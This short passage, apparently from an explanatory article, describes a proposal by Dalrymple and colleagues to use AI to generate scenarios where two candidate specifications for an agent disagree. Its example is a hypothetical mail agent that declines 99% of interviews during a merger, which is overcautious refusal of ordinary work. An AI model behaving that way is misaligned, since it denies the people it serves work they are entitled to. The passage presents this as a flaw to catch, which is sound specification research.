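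AI can help find such mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate situations in which two possible specifications give different answers. For the mail agent, it could describe a week in which the agent declines 99% of interviews because of a merger, and point out that the requirement about knowledge permits this while a limit on probabilities forbids it. The company still has to decide which requirement it wants.
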